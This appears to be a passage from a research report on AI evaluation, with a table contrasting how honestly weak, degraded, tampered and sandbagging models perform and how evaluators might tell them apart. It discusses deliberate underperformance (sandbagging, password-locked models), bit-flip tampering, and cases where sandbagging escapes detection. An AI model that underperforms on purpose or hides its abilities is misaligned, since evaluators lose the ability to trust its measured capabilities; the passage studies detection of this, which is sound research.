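Grading for these tasks needs to separate failures of reasoning from failures to deliver the answer. Among Wan and colleagues' failed runs on 20-subtask chains, again without the two excluded groups, 77% did the job correctly but returned a final answer that the grading program rejected. A test that recorded only success or failure would have counted these runs as failures to do the work. Nearly all of them came from two of the simulated settings, so the rate may be much lower elsewhere.

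### What each kind of model would look like

The table shows the results to expect from four kinds of model. A result is marked "measured" if at least one experiment described in these sections found it in some model of that kind, and "inferred" if it follows from the definitions or from related evidence. The measured results for tampering come from bit-flip attacks, and most of those for sandbagging come from password-locked models.

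| Test | Honestly weak | Degraded | Tampered | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, against the reference | No loss (inferred) | Small loss in some pruned models (measured) | Readable but usually less natural (measured) | Little or no loss (inferred) |
| Reasoning, against the reference | No loss (inferred) | Loss, sometimes severe (measured) | Severe loss (measured) | Loss compared with the unlocked model (measured) |
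| Discrepancy score | Near zero (inferred) | Positive if the writing survives (inferred) | Positive (inferred) | Positive, unless the reference also holds back (inferred) |
| Easy and hard problems | Fails the hardest first (measured) | Fails the hardest first if quantized, but may fail easy ones if pruned (measured) | Fails easy ones too (measured) | May fail easy ones and solve hard ones (measured in one imitation) |
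| Longer chains of steps | Success falls with length (measured) | Success falls faster than the reference's (inferred) | Fails even short chains (measured) | Depends on how it holds back (inferred) |
| Training on one correct solution | Small gain (measured) | Small gain (inferred) | Small gain (inferred) | Large gain in two models (measured) |

Without a reference model, a model that is simply weak can look the same as a quantized one, because both fail the hardest problems first. The weak model shows no loss when compared with a reference copy, but neither does a sandbagging model if its reference copy underperforms in the same way. To tell those two apart, the evaluator would need to try elicitation or noise injection.

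A heavily pruned model and a tampered one can each write readable text but fail easy problems. Comparing their weights with a signed original would show that both had changed, so the evaluator would also need to know whether the operator had meant to prune the model. An attacker could imitate ordinary compression by replacing a model with a badly quantized copy, and no test of its answers could show that the replacement was deliberate.

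Sandbagging can resemble either kind of damage if the model resists training. If an intruder has trained a model to underperform, a large gain from one correct solution would reveal the hidden ability but wouldn't identify who hid it.
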